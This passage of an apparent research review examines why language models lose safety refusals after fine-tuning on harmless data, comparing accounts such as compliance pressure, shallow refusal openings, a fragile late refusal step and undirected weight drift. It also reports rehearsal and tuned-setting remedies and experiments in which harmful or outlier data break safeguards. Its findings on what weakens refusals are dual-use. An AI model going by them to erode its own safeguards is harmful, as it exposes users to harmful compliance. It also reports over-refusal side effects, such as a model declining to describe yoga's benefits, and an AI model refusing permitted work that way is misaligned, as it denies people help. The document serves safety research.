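| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, harmful and safe replies | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe replies | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

The first score fails as a guide to safety because the examples it ranked safest did more harm than random ones in both datasets. The second score ranks Alpaca examples well, but in Dolly even its lowest-ranked examples did more harm on average than random ones. The Dolly result varied a lot between runs.

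Random examples show the weakness of the first score. Their average similarity to harmful data was about −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, so training on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, but harmful compliance rose. This can happen if the harmful answer and the refusal both lose probability but the refusal loses more. If the log-probability of a harmful answer falls by 0.1 and that of the refusal by 0.5, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal rise by about half. He and colleagues themselves suspected only that the first score missed some other factor.

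The high-ranking examples included many lists and maths problems. After fine-tuning on 100 list questions or 100 maths questions drawn at random from Alpaca, harmful compliance reached 39 and 56 per cent respectively, compared with 13 per cent for a general sample. Putting the general sample's answers into list form, with the instructions unchanged, had a similarly large effect. He et al. suggest that such answers shift the start of a reply away from "I'm sorry" and towards something like "1.". If so, the format of the data increases compliance by promoting openings that leave less room for a refusal, not by making the model more willing to help with maths, which it never refused.

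*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-Tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the fine-tuning data with the original safety-training data. According to the paper, safeguards weaken more when a model's internal representations of the two datasets are similar. This corresponds roughly to prompt similarity, the first factor in the analysis by Ren and colleagues described in section 1. Similar prompts let a change spread, but the replies determine its direction, so training on further refusals of similar requests would presumably strengthen refusal.

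### Examples chosen for low conflict with safety

If conflicting gradients cause the loss of refusals, a dataset without conflicting examples should do little harm. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples in two ways and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-ranked examples from each ranking. They repeated the test on the two versions of the model with extra safety training. GPT-4o mini judged whether replies were unsafe, as in section 2.

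| Llama version | Random examples | Lowest, first ranking | Lowest, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-ranked examples usually did less damage than random ones, but more than half of the replies were still unsafe in every case. For the version with the most safety training, the examples ranked low by the second method did more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the loss of refusals is but isn't necessary for it, and that the general drift from fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

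The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion, because neither ranking clearly measures conflict with safety. The first compares each example only with harmful data. The same score failed in the 2024 study, where the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced 53.1 per cent harmful compliance. A ranking that also took refusals into account might have found a much safer set.

The second ranking comes from a red-teaming study, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It estimates how unusual an example is for the model, without reference to refusals. A typical example can still lower the refusal margin.

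Even a perfect ranking would leave compliance pressure largely untested, because the low-conflict examples still came from Alpaca and each paired a request with a reply that complied. Testing this explanation would require varying that feature, for instance by comparing ordinary instruction data with equally unfamiliar harmless text that answers no request. If refusals fell just as far in both cases, rewarded compliance could not be the main cause. The test by Guo and colleagues counts against the narrower claim that a few outlying examples are responsible.

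In section 2, Qwen3-4B gave far fewer unsafe replies after training on GSM8K, even though every worked solution in that dataset does what the question asks. A push towards answering cannot explain this improvement. Either something else outweighed the push, or training on maths made the model's answers to harmful requests less usable. Compliance pressure can therefore explain only part of how harmless data affect refusals.

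### Mixing refusals back in

If harmless data push a model towards answering, adding refusals to the data should push it back. Mixing examples of an old behaviour into new training data is called rehearsal. Qi and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding harmful requests paired with refusals to Alpaca. The rates are again the share of replies that GPT-4 graded 5.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Harmful-compliance rate |
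|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The model had started at 5.5 per cent, so rehearsal undid 37 to 46 per cent of the rise. Quadrupling the number of safety examples did not help further. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning had shaped the original refusals, whereas the added examples only gave the model replies to imitate.

The partial success of rehearsal doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of refusals to catastrophic forgetting and tested several remedies for forgetting on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The remedies consistently led to less harmful compliance than standard fine-tuning. But rehearsing refusals would help whether the model was forgetting them or learning to override them.

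One of these remedies uses stored refusals to correct the direction of each training step. Let g be the gradient for the new task and s the gradient for the stored refusals. If ⟨g, s⟩ is negative, the step would make refusals less likely, and the method replaces g with

g − (⟨g, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

In the two-weight example from section 1, the algebra gradient was (2, 1) and the refusal gradient was (−1, 1), so their dot product was −1. The corrected gradient is (1.5, 1.5), and its dot product with the refusal gradient is zero. For a small enough step, refusals stay equally likely, and the model makes 90 per cent of the progress on algebra that it would make without the correction. The correction protects refusals only as far as the stored examples represent them, and Alssum and colleagues note that it may work less well when the gradients conflict.

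Rehearsal can also overshoot. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral and Llama models with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Without rehearsal, both models ended up more harmful than they began. For rehearsal, the researchers mixed 500 extra examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of the extra examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with an answer.

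According to a classifier, the share of 240 harmful requests that the Mistral model answered harmfully fell by an average of 51 percentage points. The drop could be this large only because the model had initially answered most of them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of a harmful test set. The added examples therefore taught the model to refuse many requests it had previously answered. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also rose, by 53 points. The model's scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

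Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used the same 500 examples to train the model to reproduce the original model's word scores instead of the prescribed replies. Harmful compliance ended 5.4 points below its starting level, and needless refusals rose by only 5.1 points. This method is closer to preserving a disposition, including its flaws, since a model that refused too little at the start would still refuse too little.

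Refusal examples can also restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning has removed them. Guo and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 harmless examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which reduced harmful compliance to zero. For models trained on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The researchers tested the repaired models on knowledge and reading, which would not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

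All these methods need examples of requests the model should refuse. *GR-SAP* (2026) notes that developers seldom release their original safety data, and it uses a substitute made of sampled requests and the model's own replies. Public collections of harmful requests make such examples fairly easy to find. To rehearse a disposition that has no such collection, a developer would first have to recognise that it needed protecting and then write the test situations.

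## A late and narrow step that decides between refusing and answering

A second account of lost refusals holds that the model still recognises a harmful request after benign fine-tuning, but that the step from recognising to refusing has failed. According to Guo and colleagues, this step is narrow, sits late in the network and breaks easily. The account is motivated by how quickly a few examples can restore refusals. Guo and colleagues used ten (section 3), fewer than the 11 categories of harm in their test, which makes it hard to believe that the model had forgotten which requests are harmful.

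The account is compatible with compliance pressure, which would explain why fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model more likely to answer. The fragility of the step would then explain why a modest change in that direction has such a large effect on refusals.

### The first few words

Safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the same 330 harmful requests as the 2023 study, and it opened 96 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of such openings alone, the researchers supplied them to pretrained models with no safety training and let the models continue. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

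| Pretrained model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining alone teaches a model that, in ordinary text, help rarely follows an apology for not helping. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues argue that the safety training of current models relies on this shortcut.

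They tested the idea by going through harmful answers token by token and comparing the predictions of each chat model with those of its pretrained version. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w, p(w) is the chat model's probability for w, and q(w) is the pretrained model's. It is zero when the two models agree. In both Llama and Gemma it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

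Safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals naturally decline at the start rather than halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would follow. Stopping midway is therefore a disposition that training rarely exercises. When researchers added examples that start a harmful answer and then turn into refusals, the effect of safety training extended further into the reply.

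Their evidence about fine-tuning is less direct. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on openly harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They argue that the same weakness probably explains the damage from harmless data.

Later work qualifies the finding in two ways. First, how much the effect of training concentrates on the opening words depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the effect then spreads across the assessment. Second, the shallowness is more in what the model writes than in what it represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into answers already in progress. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the model's internal state at those markers differed from its state for harmless text.

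### Directions for refusal and for harm

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). After each layer, every token has a state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer reads and modifies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied these states in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found that the states for harmful and harmless requests differ along a single direction that controls refusal. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed from their states, and refused harmless requests when more of it was added. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

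Refusal is less uniform than this suggests. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those caused by missing abilities or unclear instructions, and finds a different direction for each. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

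Harmless training disturbs the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs, recomputing the direction repeatedly during training. It turned steadily away from where it started, fastest in the first epoch and strongly in the later layers of all three models. Penalizing shifts in the models' internal states along the original direction reduced this turning and made the models safer. Strong penalties made the models worse at the new task, so some of the safety gain may have come from learning less.

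In these experiments, the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal, since the two normally occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished them by examining requests that models had handled wrongly. When a model answered a harmful request, its state at the last token of the user's instruction resembled its states for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, its state resembled those for requests it accepts.

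In a causal test, the researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's internal states in the direction of harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is good evidence for a separate representation of harm. Shifting them in the direction of refusal generally left the answer at "No". This is weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a refusing word and the shift may have favoured it whatever the model judged. When a reader of their blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, questioned this use of "refusal", the researchers replied that the direction seems to act shallowly, by eliciting refusing words.

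The post also reports that the direction for harm varies by category of harm, while the direction for refusal is more consistent. A shared refusal step could explain why training that never mentions malware or fraud weakens refusals of both.

### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues looked for the fragile step in the weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, and they combined these gradients into a Fisher matrix:

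F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The matrix F summarises how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a step of length 1 in direction v, vᵀFv is the average of ⟨gᵢ, v⟩², the squared change in log-probability estimated from each gradient gᵢ. The top eigenvalue of F, which Guo and colleagues use as their measure of sharpness, is the largest value of vᵀFv over all such directions. When sharpness is high, a small change to the weights in at least one direction strongly affects refusing.

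In the two-weight example from section 1, the refusal gradient was (−1, 1). If that were the only example, the sharpness would be 2, measured along the gradient, and a step in the direction (1, 1) would not affect refusing. The researchers calculated F separately for each block of weights because the full matrix would be far too large.

Their first result is that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top eigenvalues accounted for 49 per cent of the total for refusals and 27 per cent for correct answers to science questions, counting the 64 largest in each block. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72 and 22 per cent. Part of this difference may come from the wording of the targets, because similar targets produce similar gradients, and refusals tend to begin alike while answers to science questions differ.

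Extra safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. When the researchers fine-tuned that safer model on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold in the block that writes the layer's output into the state. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on science questions and then fine-tuned it on the same Alpaca examples. Sharpness for science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same block.

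Guo and colleagues take this rise in sharpness as the reason that refusals collapse while knowledge mostly survives. But the rise may instead be a consequence of lost refusals. Sharpness depends on squared gradients, and the gradient for a word grows roughly in proportion to 1 − p as its probability p falls. If the probability of a word in a refusal dropped from 90 to 67 per cent, its squared gradient would rise about elevenfold with no other change. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, because sharpness was low when the harmless training began, and small steps should have had little effect then.

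A falling probability alone would not explain why the middle layers became less sharp at the same time, so the location of the rise still suggests that something changed near the output. Researchers disagree on whether safety has its own place in a network. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), another case study of fine-tuning, argues that it does not.

### How complying words overtake refusing words

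Guo and colleagues also tracked the refusal margin from section 3 through the network's layers, computing it from the highest-scoring refusing word and the highest-scoring complying word. They got the scores at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts the state after any layer into word scores as if that layer were the last.

In the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, refusing words overtook complying words in the late layers. After the model had trained on 100 Alpaca examples, the score of refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score of complying words rose earlier and higher. On average, refusing words never moved ahead. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal survives and that compliance overrides it. But they measured scores only on harmful prompts. If refusing words gain just as much on harmless prompts, their rise doesn't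 show that the model still recognises harm.

The logit lens can't show which layers cause the change, so Guo and colleagues turned to activation patching. They ran the model that had lost its refusals on a harmful prompt, replaced its state at one layer with the state of the original model on the same prompt, and let the remaining layers finish. They patched only the position where the reply begins. The effect of a patch is

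E = (m_patched − m_damaged) / (m_original − m_damaged)

where each m is an average refusal margin. An effect of 1 means that the patch restored the whole margin. The effect increased with depth, and a patch at the final layer restored 96.9 per cent. The reverse patch, from the damaged model into the original one, made the original's margin negative.

The figure of 96.9 per cent is very weak evidence of where in the network the damage arose. After the final layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into word scores, so a model with the original's final state will produce nearly the original's scores regardless. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less of the margin, which suggests that later computation contributes to the loss.

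In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a final-layer patch only to measure the most that any patch could achieve. They studied six chat models that had lost their refusals through training on harmful examples, and replaced the states of all tokens in the prompt and the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a patch about halfway through the network restored at least half as many refusals as a final-layer patch. The later layers had also been trained on the harmful examples, yet they produced refusals when they received an undamaged state.

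The two studies used different training data, and Lee and colleagues used LoRA, so harmless full fine-tuning may do its damage in later layers. But the patching method could also explain the difference. When Guo and colleagues patched a single position, later layers could still use the damaged states of all the other tokens in the prompt, which would make early patches look less effective than they are.

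Lee and colleagues also repeated the training while keeping every layer up to the recovery point fixed. With a hundred harmful examples, refusals still disappeared, this time through changes in the later layers. Finding a place where refusals can be restored therefore doesn't show that protecting that place would preserve them.

### Whether recognition survives

The second account requires the model to keep recognising harm. In the most relevant test on text models, *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the model's states moved considerably towards complying and only slightly towards harmless requests. In a two-dimensional plot of the states, harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups.

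Training that deliberately reverses refusals also leaves much of this separation in place. Zhao and colleagues report that it had minimal effect on their internal measure of harmfulness. Before applying such training, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then used the same probe, unchanged, afterwards. After the models were trained on a hundred harmful examples, the probe's chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models, where guessing would give 0.5.

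Two further results make these probes weaker evidence of surviving safety training. Pretrained models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as the chat models built from them, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98, so the distinction evidently comes from pretraining. The probe's fixed cut-off between harmful and harmless also no longer worked in 49 of 72 tests, where it classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly, largely because the scores of all prompts had shifted together.

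A later layer that relied on the old cut-off would make the same mistakes. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a related change, in which harmful training rotated the internal directions for harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees. So the information about harm can remain in the states even when the rest of the network no longer uses it correctly. It is less clear whether harmless training causes shifts this large, because both studies used harmful data.

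*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* makes the strongest claim that detection survives while refusal is suppressed. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average state for harmful requests extended about 186 units along a refusal direction in a late layer. After fine-tuning on two selections of harmless recordings, that fell to about 34 and 8, and harmful compliance rose to 20 and 32 per cent. These results show that the refusal signal collapsed, but the evidence that detection survived is mainly that the sound component stayed unchanged. That component only encodes the audio. Judging whether a request is harmful presumably also depends on the language model, which the researchers trained but didn't probe for harmfulness. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal direction is uncertain because it comes from comparing 519 refused prompts with a single answered one.

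Another experiment in the same study supports the claim better. The researchers took a badly affected version of each of the three models and added a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell from 66, 24 and 30 per cent to 0, 0 and 0.6 per cent. A model must be able to tell which requests are harmful to follow this instruction selectively, but the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well.

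The paper says that fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in text models, unlike in its audio models. Results from Zhang and colleagues contradict this for harmless text data.

### Lost knowledge and lost expression

A harmful-compliance test doesn't distinguish between losing the knowledge of when to refuse and losing only the expression of that knowledge. A model that can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones scores the same as one that can tell them apart but answers anyway.

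Guo and colleagues offer two observations as evidence that damaged models still have safety knowledge but no longer express it. The first is that starting a model's response with words such as "I'm sorry" made it safer without any further training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this opening cut harmful compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with 10,000. They reason that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the models must already have it. But supplied openings also made pretrained models safer in the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, and those models had no safety training. The gap between the two Llama versions suggests that more extensive safety training had affected what follows the opening, and that some of this effect survived fine-tuning.

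The second observation is the repair described in section 3, which took only 10 or 50 safety examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports full recovery from a single safety example in five models that had been fine-tuned on harmful data. Such small sets can't teach a model about every kind of harm, so they must build on distinctions it already makes, unless they teach it to refuse everything. Some of Guo and colleagues' results give slight reason to suspect such blanket refusal. In the versions with 10,000 extra safety examples, repair after 5,000 examples lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. Accuracy rose slightly in the versions with 256.

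Even if training on ten refusals made the model refuse harmful prompts again while still answering harmless ones, this would not prove that the original safety training survived. Pretrained models already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so ten examples might be enough to teach refusal from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training would test this. If that model learned to refuse as quickly, fast recovery would show only that the fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful prompts.

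If the model still recognizes harmful requests but has stopped refusing them, the developer needs only a brief refresher or a clear system prompt. Neither would help much if the model no longer recognized such requests, because it couldn't tell when the instruction applied. It would need examples covering the full range of harmful requests, and harmless ones to show where refusing should stop. Developers would face the same choice with threat refusal if it depends on a comparable step, which section 8 considers.

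Developers could also try to make the link between recognising harm and refusing less fragile. *HARC* (2026) describes training that ties the directions for harmfulness and refusal together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to declining. Developers could instead bypass the refusal step and read the model's recognition of harm directly, using a detector like the one Zhao and colleagues built. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful prompts disguised with persuasive language, compared with 18 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. They found that it also remained effective after fine-tuning on harmful data. A developer would still need to recheck such a detector's cut-off after each round of training, given the shifted scores that Lee and colleagues observed. When Lee and colleagues reset their own cut-off using only harmless prompts, accuracy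 ranged from 45 to 97 per cent.

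## Undirected drift and training settings

In the third account of lost refusals, undirected drift, refusals change as a side effect of fitting the new data, and the change is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it. This account requires neither a push towards answering nor an especially fragile step late in the network. Section 6 discusses a related idea of drift from evolutionary game theory.

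Guo and colleagues concluded that general drift from fine-tuning is enough to break refusals, but their data could not rule out compliance pressure (section 3). The two accounts make different predictions about the refusal margin, as a short formula shows.

### How a change in the weights moves the margin

Let d be the total change in the weights over a training run, with one entry per weight. If the change is fairly small, the margin afterwards is approximately

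m + g·d + ½ d·H·d

Here m is the margin before training and g is its gradient (section 1). The second term, g·d, would be the whole change in the margin if the margin were linear in the weights. The matrix H contains the margin's second derivatives, which describe how g changes as the weights move, so the third term corrects for curvature.

The second term is zero when the weights move at right angles to g, but the margin can still fall. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a margin of 2 and a gradient of (1, 0). A change of (0, 2) gives g·d = 0. If H has −1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, the third term is ½ × (−1) × 2² = −2. The margin drops to 0, and the model refuses only half the time. A change of (0, −2) would lower the margin by the same amount, because squaring removes the sign.

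Curvature also means that random changes to the weights can systematically lower refusals if safety training has left the margin near a peak, from which most directions lead down. If each weight moves at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the second term averages zero, but the third averages ½s² times the sum of H's diagonal entries. In the example with s = 1, the margin falls by 0.5 on average.

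### Why a near-perfect behaviour can only appear to erode

Suppose that a model refuses whenever its margin is above 0, and that training shifts the margin on each harmful request by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.

| Starting margin | Average shift | Standard deviation | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
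| −2 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |

With a starting margin of 2 and no average shift, 2.3 per cent of refusals become answers. With an average shift of −1.5, 31 per cent do. If the margin starts at 0, undirected drift changes many individual replies but leaves the overall rate at 50 per cent. It makes a behaviour that the model almost never shows slightly more common.

When a behaviour's rate is close to 100 per cent, it can thus fall noticeably but not rise. Half of the shifts in the first row strengthen refusals, but they don't raise the refusal rate because the model was already refusing. The second and third rows have the same rate, although one results from a steady push and the other from large random shifts, so a fall in refusals is weak evidence of pressure against refusing.

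The margin has no ceiling, so it can distinguish undirected drift from pressure. A researcher could measure it on the same requests before and after many training runs and average the change. The average should be near zero if the drift is undirected and clearly negative if there is pressure. The runs should use different harmless datasets as well as different random seeds, because an accidental effect of one dataset will recur in every run that uses it.

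A negative average could still come from curvature. To check, the researcher could subtract the weight change d from the original model instead of adding it. This reverses the sign of g·d and leaves the curvature term unchanged. If a margin of 2 fell to 0.5 with the change added and rose to 2.5 with it subtracted, the straight-line effect would be −1 and the curvature effect −0.5.

The length of training also matters, because a steady push adds up faster than random shifts, which partly cancel. The effect of the push grows in proportion to the number of updates, at least until the model has fitted the data and the push weakens, while random shifts grow only with the square root of that number. Suppose that each update shifts the margin by −0.01 on average, plus an independent random part with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 updates, the average total shift is −0.25 and the standard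 deviation is 0.5, so the result depends mostly on chance. After 2,500 updates, the average is −25 and the standard deviation is 5.

Even without measured margins, the size of some losses is evidence against purely undirected drift. A random shift that is equally likely to go up or down can turn at most half of a model's refusals into answers, on average over many runs. A single run could exceed that if all refusals moved together, as they might if they share one late step. But then roughly half of the runs should lose no refusals. In the 100-example runs by Guo and colleagues, all 12 combinations of model, safety training and dataset ended with average harmful compliance between 59 and 86 per cent. So the shift behind these losses had a consistent direction, which came from either pressure from the data or curvature.

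### Random steps and curved paths

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why unrelated training disturbs refusals at all. Safety seems sensitive to only a few directions in weight space. If a model has 8 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random step has about one part in 80 million of its squared length along those directions. Random steps of ordinary size should therefore be almost harmless. The researchers use this prediction as a baseline, and real fine-tuning contradicts it.

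Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. Let a be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and A the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t a + ½ t² A·a

The first part may avoid the sensitive directions completely. The second part comes from the gradient changing direction as the weights move, and it can point into the sensitive directions. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time early in a run would multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the first part had already pointed in a sensitive direction. This could make the loss of refusals look sudden after a period of little change.

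Springer and colleagues' theory has two important limits. First, they describe the damage as inevitable only if the path bends into the sensitive directions, and they don't measure this bending in language models because the calculation takes too much compute. Second, they expand the expected log-probability of good replies rather than the refusal margin, and they assume that the original model is already optimal. That assumption makes the gradient zero and rules out any improvement, so the theory can't show whether drift in the refusal margin has a preferred direction.

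Their experiments test the simpler idea that damage depends on how far the weights have moved in sensitive directions. They calculated d·F·d, where F is the Fisher matrix from section 4, for two small models trained on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, this score was generally higher for the datasets that did the most harm. But 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers' method had picked out as risky scored about the same as the harmless sets, even though training on them raised the average harmfulness grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, to about 3.7 in both models. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

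The harmless sets also affected the two models very differently. After full fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems, the average grade rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, Llama's grade stayed at 1.10. Both models started close to the lowest possible grade, so the ceiling effect applies to these figures, and they don't show whether any individual refusals became firmer.

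### What random noise does

The closest thing to a direct test of undirected drift is in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* by Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to a chat model's weights without any further training. As they increased the noise, refusals disappeared while the model's usefulness declined only slowly. Random movement in the weights can therefore remove refusals before it ruins the model, without any pressure towards answering.

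Random noise moved the weights much farther than fine-tuning did, so this result may not contradict the prediction that random steps are harmless. Refusals vanished when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight. In a model with seven billion weights, like the Llama-2 model that Kim and colleagues mainly studied, that adds up to a distance of 0.004 × √7,000,000,000, or about 335. Their plot of fine-tuned models shows weight distances of at most about 6. If both figures use ordinary straight-line distance, fine-tuning removes refusals with a small fraction of the movement that random noise needs, so its movement must be much better aimed at whatever refusals depend on, even though nobody intended it.

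The noise experiment also began with a model that refused nearly all the test requests, so it could only reveal losses. Adding the same noise to a model that refuses half of them could reveal gains as well. A refusal rate that stayed near half would suggest shifts in both directions, while a fall would point to curvature or general damage.

Distance predicts forgetting poorly in other settings too. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. They compared how well several measures of change predicted the network's loss of clothing recognition. The size of the weight change explained between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation, depending on how they measured size. The measures that reached 58 per cent include one that weights each change by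 its Fisher sensitivity for the old task, much like the score that Springer and colleagues used. The KL divergence (section 4) between the old and new models' answers on the new task was the best predictor, explaining 96 per cent.

In language models, the same divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. These results suggest that developers should worry more about how much fine-tuning changes the model's answers on the new task than about how far it moves the weights. But the benchmarks used to measure forgetting covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, and none measured refusals.

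*AsFT* adds that direction matters for safety in particular. Moving an aligned model's weights along the line that connects them to the unaligned model's weights preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to that line quickly reduced it. The paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all but a few directions are harmless, unless the harmful movements were large or happened to include the sensitive directions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the shape of the loss around harmful content survives fine-tuning, and takes this as evidence that training displaces safety behaviour without erasing it.

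### How much the settings matter

If models lose refusals through large or unstable weight changes, gentler training should preserve them. Researchers disagree about how much gentler training can help. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well a model can keep its safety while gaining a new capability. Kim and colleagues argue that much of the observed loss comes from poor training choices.

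They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and counted every reply to AdvBench that lacked a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. With standard settings, the unsafe rate was 16.0 per cent. A better combination of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (averaging over several batches before each update) lowered it to 4.6 per cent. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well it follows instructions, rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. On Alpaca, tuning the settings in the same way lowered the unsafe rate from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly. Phrase matching is unreliable, as section 2 explained, but grades from GPT-4o improved as well.

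They also tried averaging the weights over the course of training:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

Here θₜ is the weights after update t, θ̄ₜ is their running average, and η is the old average's share of the new one. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe replies after training on Dolly. The requests in WildJailbreak are disguised.

| Model and test | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
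|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3-3B, AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3-3B, WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Better settings clearly help with the blunt requests in AdvBench. In most cases, though, the models still gave unsafe replies to about half or more of the disguised requests. Some of those replies may not be due to fine-tuning, since the comparison doesn't include the models' rates before training. Tuned settings also made all three models answer fewer harmless requests, by 5 to 9 percentage points, so part of the apparent gain in safety was extra caution.

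Kim and colleagues say averaging works because the original weights keep the model close to its safe starting point. But in their formula, with η = 0.25, the value they found best, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. The benefit more likely comes from smoothing out recent updates, or from some detail of how they applied the average during training.

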